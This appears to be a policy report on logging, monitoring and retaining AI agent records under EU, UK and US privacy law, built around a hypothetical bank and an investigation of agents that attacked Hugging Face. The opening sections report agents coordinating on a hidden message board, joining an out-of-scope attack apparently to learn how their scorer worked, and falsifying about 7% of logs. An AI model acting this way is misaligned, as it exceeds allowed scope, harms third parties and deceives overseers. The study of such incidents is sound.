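The investigators needed both the message board and the agents' transcripts. Agents posted under names they had made up, and a message didn't show what its sender did next. Each transcript covered only one agent, so it gave a partial view of the group. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators could follow instructions from one agent to another. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. A monitor that read one run at a time would have had great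 difficulty finding this.

A log of actions alone would have shown the agents breaking into a site that might hold solutions to their test, which looks like an attempt to steal the answers. But after reading the agents' written reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. The investigators also found that agents had recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, yet joined in. A model's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it acts, but without it the investigators could only have guessed why the agents attacked the site.

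Linking the attack to OpenAI took much less information. On 20 July, the company's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that its agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in, and its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server. These matching identifiers connected the two investigations without either company having to show the other any prompts or reasoning. The companies could have compared hashes of the credentials.

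Many of OpenAI's research workloads also shared one login for the package server, so the investigators couldn't tell from the login alone which agent had done what. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for single actions. The investigators had to estimate when each action happened, and tested their method on 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A separate login for each run and a recorded time for each step would have spared them much of this work, with very little extra storage or loss of privacy.

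To find out how complete their records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts had gaps, so they could see only a little over 90% of the activity. The bank could run the same check by picking 100 account openings at random from its main system and looking for each one in its traces.

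A complete transcript can also be false. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the log show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments. A hash would not have exposed the false entries, because it shows only that nobody has changed a record since it was created. To catch a false entry, someone has to compare it with a record the agent can't write to, such as the log of the system that received the command.

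A transcript also does not show what an agent would have done in slightly different circumstances, and the investigators could not test this because they could not run the research model behind most of the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models and reproduce their behaviour.

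### How long the investigators needed the records

The dates of the incident give some idea of how long investigators need records. The events that led to the attack began on 8 July, and OpenAI received the alert that started its response 11 days later, on 19 July. A strict 30-day limit on retention would have preserved the records from that period. But OpenAI traces the agents' first message to one another back to 12 May, 68 days before the alert, so the company could have reconstructed the attack but would have lost the records of how the behaviour began.

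Outside investigators need the records for even longer. Wijk and colleagues received their fullest set of transcripts for a visit that began on 15 August. Under a strict 30-day limit, OpenAI would by then have deleted everything from before 16 July, including the entire attack on Hugging Face. Companies could keep all records for longer, or they could suspend deletion only for the affected runs as soon as an investigation begins. The second option works if someone notices the incident within the normal retention period.

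Keeping records longer would not have fixed OpenAI's slow response. The company had the records, but the people responsible for incident response did not yet see what they meant. An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet around 26 May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call linked the activity to a test and advised that they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI accepts that it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

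The bank should be careful about copying OpenAI's approach to records. The agents in July were working on security tests, so their transcripts presumably held little about members of the public, while each of the bank's traces concerns an applicant. So keeping everything in case of an incident is much easier to justify in OpenAI's test environment than at the bank.

### Storage is cheap, but exposure grows with it

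Srikumar and Nguyen raise the cost of storing and processing the records as an objection to full logging. For the bank in this example, the storage cost is too low to support that objection, even over several months. The table uses the earlier estimates of 20 kilobytes a step and two other people in each file, and assumes that storage costs 3 cents per gigabyte per month and that nobody appears twice.

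| Retention window | Text stored | Monthly cost | Applicants | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 300 GB | $9 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| 183 days | 1.83 TB | $55 | 1.83 million | 3.66 million |

The assumed size could be much too low. A language model doesn't retain earlier calls, so the agent's software typically sends it the history of the run at each step. If the logging software saves that whole prompt every time, the record of step 50 also contains the previous 49. One run then takes up as much space as 1,275 steps (1 + 2 + … + 50), about 25 times the earlier estimate. The bank would store 255 gigabytes a day and about 47 terabytes over 183 days, which would cost some $1,400 a month. That is still small for a bank that handles 10,000 applications a day, and the bank could avoid most of it by saving only what is new at each step.

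Processing traces costs far more than storing them. In the earlier example, running the expensive model on one day's traces cost $3,000, enough to pay for more than four years of storage at $55 a month. The July investigation cost about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. Even then, the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, one of which missed a large amount of data without anyone noticing for some time.

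IT-Online's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026) reports a survey by Cisco's Splunk division in which 57% of 2,050 IT and engineering staff said that telemetry (the data that systems send about their own operation) cost more than the infrastructure it monitored. Splunk sells monitoring software, and the figure covers telemetry in general, so it doesn't show what agent traces cost. Snowflake, a data company that also sells monitoring software, describes cloud storage as a low-cost way to keep detailed traces, but reports that teams often sample or discard data to save money and then lack it when they need it most. Both accounts make sense if the money goes mainly on collecting, indexing and searching the data rather than storing it.

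Srikumar and Nguyen are therefore right about processing, and a bank could respond by storing everything and reading very little of it. That would be the worst arrangement for privacy, because the bank would hold millions of people's details and get little monitoring in return. The number of applicants exposed at any time is

N = r × T

where r is the number of new applicants a day and T is the retention window in days. Going from 30 to 183 days would cost the bank about $46 a month and expose another 1.53 million applicants to a breach or a curious employee. At that price, the storage bill gives nobody a reason to delete anything.

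The bank could hold less data by keeping some runs for less time than others. Suppose it keeps the content of all runs for 30 days, but keeps the content of the 300 daily refusals for 183 days. It would hold the content of 300,000 + (300 × 153) = 345,900 runs, 81% fewer than if it kept everything for 183 days. It could still hear appeals against refusals, and could keep hashes to look for patterns that develop slowly. But if a new question arose, it could not check the content of an ordinary run from three months ago. Any metadata it kept about the other applicants would still be personal data if the bank could link that metadata to a person.

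### Joining records that several companies hold

Even if the bank keeps complete records of its own, it may not have the whole run, because the provider and the company that screens names each log what passes through their own systems. Snowflake says its customers often find the information scattered like this, and that some can't trace a request once it leaves their own systems. Investigating a complaint can then take hours or days. The companies may also delete their logs at different times. If the screening company deletes its log after seven days, nobody can reconstruct the full run on day eight, even though the other logs still contain the applicant's details.

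Engineers join such records by giving each run an identifier and attaching it to every request. They break the run into spans, each of which records one operation with its start and end times, the operation that called it and some labels. In the bank's case, one span would cover the whole application, and each call to the model or a tool would have its own span inside it. If the bank sends the run's identifier with the sanctions search, the screening company can later find the matching entry without searching by name. An agent identifier also shows which agent made the call, which OpenAI's shared login obscured.

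Identifiers also create a privacy risk, because they make it easy to combine records held by separate companies. Using a new random identifier for each run limits this risk, since that identifier can't link an applicant's dealings with the bank to anything else. A permanent identifier for an agent is fairly harmless if the agent serves thousands of people, but if the agent works for only one person, the identifier can be used to track that person.

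Identifiers are of little use if every company records different things under different names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops common formats for telemetry, is working on conventions for generative AI. Its *AI Agent Observability* explains that shared standards are necessary to keep developers from being locked into the format of one vendor or framework (a software kit for building agents). A common format should let an investigator read a model call in one company's log and a tool call in another's without translating between them. *AgentTrace* (2026) proposes a broader format that covers an agent's reasoning, operations and context. The reasoning would help explain incidents but may also contain the agent's guesses about people.

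Whether a trace contains the content of prompts and tool calls depends on the software and its settings. Microsoft's developer documentation classes prompts, responses, tool-call arguments and results as sensitive data, which is recorded only if developers enable it. Microsoft advises enabling this only in development or testing, because production logs might expose users' information. Snowflake's planned tools, which also follow the OpenTelemetry conventions, capture prompts and responses. So a bank can't assume that traces are free of personal data because they follow the standard.

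If the bank followed Microsoft's advice, its production traces would show which tools the agent called, in what order and how long each call took. But they wouldn't show why the agent refused someone, so the bank would need to store that content separately, with stricter access controls and its own deletion date.

Traces can also leave out who authorised an action. Kovrr, a vendor, finds in its *OTel Report 2026* (2026) that OpenTelemetry traces help reconstruct what happened in a session and in what order, but argues that engineers designed this kind of tracing to find performance faults, not to establish who approved an action. For example, an entry that shows an employee's account approving a doubtful match doesn't show whether the employee had the authority to approve it. TinyFish's *Records nobody reads until something breaks* describes a draft internet standard for high-risk actions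 that would require two linked records, one of the authorisation before the action and one of the outcome afterwards, so that it would be clear if either were missing. These records could be almost entirely metadata, so they would add little personal data.

Many agents don't yet produce records of this quality. Partnership on AI's *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* finds that current frameworks do not consistently generate the records businesses need to monitor agents. The bank can't fix this by keeping records longer, because the software never created the missing ones. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) offers a useful list of what to check for, comparing logging methods by whether they capture whole runs, individual calls, exchanges between agents, inputs and results, times and costs, reasoning, and permissions.

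*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, offers no traces in OpenTelemetry's format and no alerts for unusual behaviour. The platform keeps only a rolling window of recent logs, with no searchable history. This incidentally limits how much personal data builds up, but someone who complains late may find that the evidence has gone.

Part of the problem is deciding who is responsible. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* reports that 38% of respondents to the Splunk survey said their organisation had not clearly assigned responsibility for monitoring AI. Another 42% said their main difficulty was that a different team was responsible. At the bank, the engineers who build the agent would probably choose the logging settings, but the complaints team would need the content and the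 privacy team would have to justify keeping it. If the engineers choose alone, the complaints team may not learn which records are missing until the first appeal.

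## What limits does privacy law set on monitoring?

The GDPR allows a bank to monitor its agents, but the bank must be able to justify what the monitor reads, keeps and does. A monitor would probably comply if it has narrow purposes, keeps data only briefly and sends doubtful cases to a person. The bank is more likely to break the law if its traces hold sensitive details such as health or religion, if a flag alone leads to a refusal, or if the monitor reads private messages. Regulators have not finished their guidance on agents, so several of these conclusions rest on court rulings about older technology such as credit scores.

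### Purpose (Article 5)

Article 5 requires the bank to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". "AI safety" would be too vague to meet this requirement. A 2013 opinion from the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU regulators that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) later replaced, gave "IT-security purposes" as an example of wording that is usually too vague. The bank could instead write that the monitor checks whether agents finish the sanctions search before they open an account, and whether documents contain hidden instructions. It can then decide for each purpose what data the monitor may read and when to delete that data.

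The wording also limits how the bank can use the data later. The bank could use a monitor that reads payslips to tell its marketing team whose salary has just gone up, but that use has nothing to do with checking agents and would not be allowed. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) lists such "purpose creep" among the risks that the ICO sees in agents with open-ended tasks. A monitor carries the same risk because it has access to the same data as the agents.

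Article 5 also requires accurate data. In the earlier cascade example, about five honest applicants a day, or some 1,800 a year, reached a human reviewer. If the note "possible forged document" stays on their files after the reviewer clears them, another agent may read it and treat them as suspects. TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) reports that the ICO similarly worries about inaccurate information spreading from one agent to the next. The bank should delete the note or attach the reviewer's decision to it.

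### Lawful basis (Article 6)

Every use of personal data needs one of six lawful bases. Consent wouldn't work here. Applicants who can't open an account without agreeing to the monitor have little free choice, and nobody has asked the partner on the electricity bill. The bank could point to its contract with the applicant, but that basis covers only what is objectively necessary to deliver the service. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO's view is that terms of service can't justify everything an agent goes on to do. A legal duty to screen customers may cover the monitor's check on the sanctions search. For most other monitoring, the bank would have to rely on its legitimate interests, which involves a test with three steps:

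1. **Is the interest legitimate?** This step is easy to pass, since the GDPR's own preamble names fraud prevention and network security as examples.
2. **Is the processing necessary?** It isn't if a less intrusive method would work about as well. A monitor that reads whole documents only to check the order of the agent's steps would fail. One that reads payslips to find hidden instructions would probably pass.
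3. **Do the person's interests override the bank's?** This depends on how sensitive the data are, what people would reasonably expect and what could happen to them.

The bank could gather evidence for the second step by running two monitors on the same invented applicants, one with full text and one with metadata only. If the full-text monitor caught no more faults than the metadata monitor, the bank would have no justification for reading the text.

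The result of the third step can differ between people in the same trace. Someone who applies for a bank account expects fraud checks, but the payroll clerk who signed the applicant's payslip does not expect the bank's software to analyze her. A monitor that deletes her name when the run ends would probably pass, but one that kept a list of clerks whose signatures often appear on suspicious payslips would need a much better justification.

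Public authorities can't use legitimate interests as the lawful basis for their official tasks, so a benefits office that monitored its agents would need a basis in legislation. A provider that reads the bank's traces for its own purposes needs its own lawful basis, because the bank's doesn't cover that use.

### Sensitive data (Article 9)

Article 9 forbids using data about health, religion, trade-union membership, sexual orientation and some other subjects unless an exception applies. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions, so monitoring can pass the three-step test and still be unlawful. A payslip may include this kind of data, such as sick pay, union dues or, in Germany, church tax.

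Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make this harder for the bank. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the court held that publishing the name of someone's partner could indirectly reveal their sexual orientation, and that Article 9 covers such indirect disclosures. The name on the electricity bill could reveal the same thing. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court held that if a company collects a set of data as a block and can't separate the items, one sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9's ban.

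Read strictly, the two rulings together would put a large share of the bank's traces under Article 9. But the first case was about publication on the internet, and the second was about tracking people for advertising. Both expose people far more than a scan that software discards a second later. The court might treat such a scan more leniently, but relying on that would be risky for the bank.

The exceptions most likely to help are those for legal claims and for substantial public interests set out in law. From July 2027, the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will let banks use sensitive data, with safeguards, where strictly necessary to prevent money laundering. That could cover a monitor that checks the sanctions search, but probably not one that checks how politely agents write to applicants.

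The safest approach is to remove the sensitive lines before the agent or the monitor reads the payslip, since union dues aren't needed to check someone's identity. Keeping every payslip in the monitoring log for six months in case it proves useful would almost certainly violate privacy law.

### Notice to people who never dealt with the agent (Article 14)

The bank can tell applicants about the monitor on the application form. Article 14 requires it to notify people whose data came from somebody else. The notice must say who the bank is, what data it has, where the data came from and why the bank uses it, and must normally be given within a month. By the earlier estimate, that would mean up to 20,000 notices a day.

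There is an exemption where telling people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A company that uses it must protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information. How well the exemption fits depends on the person:

- **The strangers.** The bank has their names from sanctions and fraud lists but often no address, so a public notice is probably enough.
- **The clerk.** The bank could write to her at work, but the letter would reveal that a colleague had applied for an account.
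- **The partner.** The bank has an address for the partner, because it's on the bill.

The address matters because of a Polish case. In 2019, Poland's data protection authority fined Bisnode, a company that sold business information, about €220,000. Bisnode had put a notice on its website instead of contacting millions of people whose postal addresses or phone numbers it held. A Warsaw court later annulled the fine but upheld the duty to inform people who were still in business. So the bank can't claim an exemption for the partner just because postage is expensive. The bank has a better argument than Bisnode, though, because it has the partner's name only because it was on a bill, while Bisnode made its money from the data.

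The bank could avoid most of this by not keeping the names. It could ask applicants to cover other people's details before they upload a document, and have software black out whatever they miss. A bank that does this and publishes a clear notice would probably pass, but one that mentions the monitor only in the applicant's terms and conditions would fail.

The EDPB made the duty of transparency the subject of its coordinated enforcement for 2026, according to Buza and Giardini (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*.

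### Access and erasure (Articles 15 and 17)

People can ask for a copy of their data, and the bank normally has a month to reply. The copy should include the monitor's conclusions. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, and the note "possible forged document" is similar. The bank may have to withhold the note if it has reported the applicant for suspected money laundering, because the law forbids banks to tip off suspects. It may also have to remove the partner's and the clerk's details from the applicant's copy.

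If the monitor made an automated decision about someone, the bank must also explain the logic behind it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court required an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied, and held that a complex formula alone was not enough. Probes make this difficult because they add up thousands of weighted numbers from inside a model. The bank could explain a refusal much more easily if a probe only flagged the case and a later stage gave its reasons in words.

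People can demand erasure if the bank no longer needs their data, or if they object and the bank has no overriding reason to keep it. The bank may refuse if it has a legal duty to keep the data or needs it for a legal claim. So it can keep the trace of a rejected applicant who is appealing. It should erase an accepted applicant's trace when the retention period ends, even if nobody asks.

To meet such requests, the bank has to find every copy, including the ones its suppliers hold. An index by name would help, but it would also let any employee with access look up the partner and the clerk. Under Article 11, a company that can't identify people in its records doesn't have to collect more data just to answer their requests. If the bank files traces only under a run code, the partner may have to give the application number before the bank can find the relevant traces.

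### Impact assessment (Article 35)

If the monitor is likely to pose a high risk to people, the bank must assess its effects on them before switching it on. In their guidance, EU regulators list nine warning signs and treat two as usually enough to require an assessment. The bank's monitor has at least four: it scores people, observes them systematically, handles data on a large scale and uses new technology.

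A good assessment would contain measurements, such as how many harmful runs the monitor catches with and without document text, and whether most of its false flags involve applicants with foreign payslips. An assessment that the bank wrote after launch or copied from the vendor's brochure would fail. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, also recommends evidence-based assessment in its guidance on agents, according to JD Supra's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*. If the bank can't reduce a high risk, it must consult its regulator before it starts. The regulator has up to eight weeks to give advice and can take six more in complex cases.

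### When a flag counts as an automated decision (Article 22)

Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Refusing someone a bank account is very likely significant too, since it's hard to receive a salary or rent a home without one.

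The main ruling is about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-reference agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had supplied a negative score. She asked the agency to explain the score, but it described its method only in general terms, arguing that the details were a trade secret and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise people could not get an explanation from either company, because the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

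The same reasoning can apply to a monitor's flags, depending on what happens after them.

| What the flag does | Is it an Article 22 decision? |
|---|---|
| Pauses an application for two hours until an employee looks at it | Probably not, because the effect is small |
| Refuses the applicant and sends the letter | Yes |
| Goes to an employee who confirms nearly every flag within seconds | Probably, because the employee draws strongly on the flag |
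| Freezes an existing customer's account over a weekend | Quite possibly, because the customer may be unable to pay for food or rent |
| Stops the agent from refusing someone, pending review | Probably not, because it delays a harmful decision |

If the bank buys its flags from the provider and nearly always follows them, the provider may be making the decision, as SCHUFA did. It would then owe an explanation to applicants it doesn't know. SCHUFA scored named people, while a provider's monitor scores an agent's conduct, so the comparison is imperfect. But a flag such as "possible forged document" is also an assessment of the applicant.

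Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on contract or consent, the bank must let people get a human review, give their side and contest the result. The anti-money-laundering regulation will require meaningful human intervention when automated customer checks lead to a refusal.

Legal 500 reports that the ICO wants organisations to look at the whole workflow, because one human step in a chain of machine decisions isn't necessarily meaningful. The reviewer should have the authority to change the outcome and enough training to understand the system's limits. Even a good monitor can't count as the human check on the agent.

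Reviewing the agents' proposed refusals could cost the bank more than the monitor does. If agents propose 300 refusals a day and each takes 20 minutes to review properly, the bank needs 100 hours of work a day, or about 13 full-time reviewers.

### Coded records and safety signals

The bank can reduce its exposure by passing on coded records, or a safety signal limited to the kind of risk. European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation* sums up when such data are not personal for the recipient, based on the 2025 SRB ruling on coded comments sent to Deloitte. The safeguards must prevent identification, the recipient must be unable to lift them, and it must have no other means of identifying people that it is reasonably likely to use.

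| What is sent | Who receives it | Is it personal data for the recipient? |
|---|---|---|
| "Possible document fraud, run 4821" | The bank, from the provider | Yes, because the bank can look up the run |
| A coded trace with the text of the payslip | An outside auditor | Probably, because employer, job title and salary may identify someone |
| Coded tool names and times | An outside auditor | Probably not, if the auditor has no key and nothing to match them with |
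| "12 sanctions searches skipped this week" | The provider | No, unless the number could be tied to particular people |

The same signal can therefore be anonymous for one company and personal data for another. If the auditor sends the coded times back to the bank with a comment on one run, the comment is personal data for the bank.

A European Commission decision of July 2026 is an early application of the ruling. The decision, made under the EU's Digital Markets Act, sets the terms on which Alphabet, Google's parent company, must give rival search engines its search data. Recipients may not re-identify users or link the data to other datasets, and independent auditors check that they comply. Because of these safeguards, the Commission concluded that users' data would be anonymous for the recipients. European Law Blog points out that a national data protection authority could still disagree.

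The duty to anonymise in that decision protects only the person who typed the search. If the search names someone else, the information about that person may remain personal data. The same could be true of the bank's traces. Replacing the applicant's name with a code does not protect the partner, whose name is still in the text of the bill.

The EU may change the rules on coded data. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the definition of personal data to state that the same data can be personal for one holder but not for another. Member states' governments want to keep the current definition and add a separate provision on coded data. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), they also want to clarify the lawful basis for using personal data in AI, add safeguards to proposed exceptions for sensitive data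 in the development and operation of AI systems, and ease some duties to inform people in low-risk situations. A monitor might benefit from all of these changes, but none of them is law yet.

### The ICO's call for evidence

On 8 October 2026, the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents and set out what it currently expects. The call contained 45 questions (National Law Review, *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI*, 2026). It closed on 20 November, and the ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027, according to William Malcolm, its executive director for regulatory risk and innovation (*Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, 2026).

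The ICO reads the term "controller" broadly. Legal 500 reports that some developers had claimed to be controllers only for building, maintaining and securing their systems, and had left responsibility for everything later to their customers. The ICO replied that whoever decides on protocols, permissions and access controls may be determining how personal data are used, and so may be a controller. A provider that decides what its monitor logs and blocks would fit that description, even if the bank chose the agent's task. The bank and the provider could then both be controllers for parts of the same run, with separate duties to the applicant and the partner.

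The ICO also expects organisations to be able to reconstruct what happened when an agent behaves unexpectedly, and suggests logging as a way to do this. It limits the reuse of personal data too, and a new use isn't compatible with the original purpose just because an agent found it. Work solely for "internal, commercial product development" is unlikely to qualify for the research rules, even if the organisation calls it research.

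The last two expectations are in tension. The bank can't know which decisions it will have to reconstruct, so it has a reason to log everything in detail. But a more detailed log is also more useful for other purposes, most of which the ICO would question.

Suppose a bank's monitor keeps flagging applicants with foreign payslips. Reviewers reconstruct 200 cases and find that the unfamiliar layout triggered the flags. The obvious remedy is to retrain the monitor on those cases. But the bank kept the log so that reviewers could reconstruct cases, and retraining is a second use. If the bank can't retrain the monitor, it will keep making the same error even though the bank understands the cause.

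Some legal sources support retraining. According to Legal 500, the ICO's February 2026 guidance accepted that training an algorithm to make better decisions, for example by reducing bias, can count as scientific research. In *Digi* (2022), the Court of Justice considered a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customer data into a test database to fix a fault. The court accepted that testing and correcting errors could be compatible with the purpose the data was collected for, but held that the company could not keep the copy for longer than the tests needed.

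So the bank should name error correction as a purpose from the start, use the 200 cases instead of the whole archive, and delete them when the new version works. A provider that wanted to use the same cases to improve a monitor it sells to other banks would have a much weaker argument.

### The Global Privacy Assembly's resolution

Data protection authorities from around the world meet each year as the Global Privacy Assembly. At its meeting in Brussels on 16–18 November 2026, the Assembly adopted a resolution on privacy-protective agentic AI. Canada's privacy commissioner sponsored it, and Malcolm writes that the ICO co-sponsored it. According to LSDI, an Italian website, the resolution's main points are that data protection duties apply to agents and that human oversight matters. The Assembly had also addressed oversight in its *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving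 AI systems* (2025).

These resolutions don't bind companies, but they make it less likely that a bank could avoid the demand for human review by moving its monitoring to another country whose regulator belongs to the Assembly. LSDI's *GPA 2026* lists another resolution from the same meeting, on sharing data responsibly to fight money laundering and terrorist financing. A bank that wants to warn other banks about a forger its monitor has found would need to consider that resolution too.

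### Employees who work with agents

Monitoring agents also involves monitoring the people who work with them. The bank's traces show when each employee answered, how long they took and how often they approved a doubtful match. If employees give agents written instructions, the traces may also contain complaints about a manager or someone's reason for needing Friday off.

Employers can rarely rely on consent, because employees may feel unable to refuse. The GDPR also lets member states add their own rules for the workplace. In Germany, for example, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' conduct or performance.

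The leading European case is *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017). A company had read an engineer's messages on an account he had set up for customers' enquiries, including private ones to his brother and fiancée, and then dismissed him for using the account personally. The European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had failed to protect his private life. The national courts should have checked whether the employer had a good enough reason to read the messages, whether something less intrusive would have worked, and whether it had warned him in advance that it might read their content, since a general ban on private use was not enough warning.

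By that standard, the bank could use its traces to investigate an employee's approval of a forged passport, if it had told staff it might do this. Using them to rank all employees by speed each week would be much harder to defend, because the bank set up the monitor to check agents.

Article 22 complicates this because the bank has to show that its human reviews are meaningful. That requires measuring whether reviewers read the files and sometimes overrule the machine. Figures for the whole team would usually be enough. If the team spends 18 minutes on each flag and overrules 15% of them, the bank has a reasonable case without naming anyone. It would need to look at one person's record only if the team's figures suggested that somebody was approving flags without reading the files.

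### Private messages and the lapsed scanning rule

Messages between people have extra protection in the EU. The ePrivacy Directive forbids others from intercepting or storing users' communications without the consent of the users concerned, unless legislation allows it. Since December 2020, the rule has covered web-based email and messaging apps as well as telephone companies.

The change unintentionally cast doubt on whether companies could keep voluntarily scanning messages for child sexual abuse material, as some had been doing. In 2021, the EU passed a temporary exemption, called a derogation, which it later extended to April 2026. Buza and Giardini report that the European Parliament supported extending it until 2027 but then rejected the Commission's proposal to extend it until 2028. The exemption expired, and in mid-April 2026 Parliament and the member states were still negotiating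 a permanent framework.

Voluntary scanning of private messages for child abuse needed a special exemption from privacy law, and that exemption lapsed while legislators disagreed about its replacement. Few purposes have as much public support as detecting child abuse, so this is a discouraging precedent for monitoring private messages for AI safety.

The precedent covers only some monitoring of agents. When the bank's agent writes to an applicant, the bank is a party to the message and isn't intercepting it. A person who types a request into an AI system isn't writing to another person, so the directive's rules on messages may not apply. A personal agent that reads someone's inbox is a harder case, because the provider's monitor may read messages from friends and colleagues who have not agreed to be monitored.

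Ireland's Data Protection Commission points out in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) that when an agent has access to a conversation, the other people in it probably don't know. The regulator considers training AI models on private communications a breach of the GDPR, and it obtained commitments from several companies not to do so. The statement is about training, so it doesn't settle whether a provider may scan the same messages for signs that an agent is misbehaving. But a provider that wanted to train its monitor on those messages would probably face the same objection.

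### The UK and the US

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some limits on automated decisions, as Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI* notes. Companies can now let software make significant decisions in more situations, though they must still offer a human review on request, and stricter limits remain for sensitive data. The act also lists purposes, including the detection of crime, for which a company can skip the third step of the legitimate-interests test. A UK bank could use this exemption for a monitor that looks for forged documents. It could not let the monitor refuse an applicant without human involvement, because the act bars fully automated significant decisions that rely on the exemption.

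The US has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Federal wiretapping law usually permits a company to record a conversation if one party agrees, but some states, including California, require everyone's agreement for confidential conversations. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal court in California let a lawsuit proceed against Google over software that analysed customer-service calls for other companies. The callers alleged that Google was able to use the calls for its own purposes, and the court held that this was enough to treat Google as an outsider to the conversation. The issue is similar to the European question of when a processor becomes a controller, but in California the ability to use the data may be enough, even if the company never uses it.

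### Does privacy law block monitoring?

Some people see privacy law as an obstacle to monitoring. The UK government, in *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies*, accepts that new technology may test how the rules work and that unintended effects could limit the technology's benefits. The July incident at OpenAI supports this view, since a strict 30-day limit on keeping records would have meant deleting the earliest evidence. A careful lawyer can't promise that it is lawful to keep records for longer, or to scan a payslip that shows union dues. A company that fears a fine may monitor less, which could leave applicants worse off.

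Others think companies read the law as stricter than it is. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data secure, and regulators treat unmonitored agents as a risk to the people whose data the agents handle. The AEPD's list of threats includes hidden instructions and silent leaks of personal data, which a company would struggle to detect without monitoring. On this view, companies that blame the GDPR for poor monitoring have usually not decided what their monitoring is for.

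For the bank, the second view is mostly right. Nearly every practice that failed in this analysis has a lawful alternative, such as blacking out a line on a payslip or sending a flag to an employee who has time to read it. The first view is stronger for sensitive data that software can't reliably remove, and for messages from people who never agreed to an agent's presence. In those cases the bank or provider may need new legislation, and the scanning exemption shows that legislators may not provide it.

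## Which laws require records to be kept, and who can demand them?

From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of some high-risk AI systems for at least six months. The bank's onboarding agent probably falls outside that rule unless it also judges whether applicants can repay credit. Anti-money-laundering law already requires the bank to keep identity records for five years. Supervisors, police and courts can demand records that a company still holds. A court can also order the company to stop deleting them, so the company can't promise customers that it will always delete records on schedule.

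### Which agents are high-risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. The rest have particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the purpose the supplier intends. Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself take a system off the list.

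The Commission considers a bank account an essential service, but an agent that helps people open one is high-risk only if it evaluates their creditworthiness. Checks for money laundering are not high-risk unless they are linked to a credit assessment. The table applies the draft to the bank.

| What the system does | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Checks a passport and searches sanctions lists | Probably not |
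| Looks for forged payslips | No, if detecting fraud is its main purpose |
| Uses the salary on a payslip to decide whether someone can have an overdraft | Yes |
| Passes the salary to a second agent that scores credit | Yes, because the Commission treats linked agents with a joint purpose as one system |
| Ranks employees by how they handle doubtful matches | Probably, because it evaluates people at work |

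The last row means that a monitor can be high-risk even if the agent it watches isn't.

Many agents are built for general use, so their purpose is harder to determine. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a supplier advertises an agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses would count as intended. A bank that turns a general-purpose agent into a credit scorer against its supplier's instructions may take on the supplier's duties. The guidelines won't be binding even when final, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

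The duties were to begin in August 2026. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to technical standards that weren't ready. Most systems on the market by the relevant date are covered only once their design changes significantly. A bank that launched a credit agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the logging duty until it significantly redesigned the agent. The Act doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant design change.

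### What the logs must contain

The EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Under *Article 12*, as published online by the Future of Life Institute, the log must help people identify risks and major modifications, monitor the system after sale, and oversee its daily operation. The Act lists what to record only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where the log must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it.

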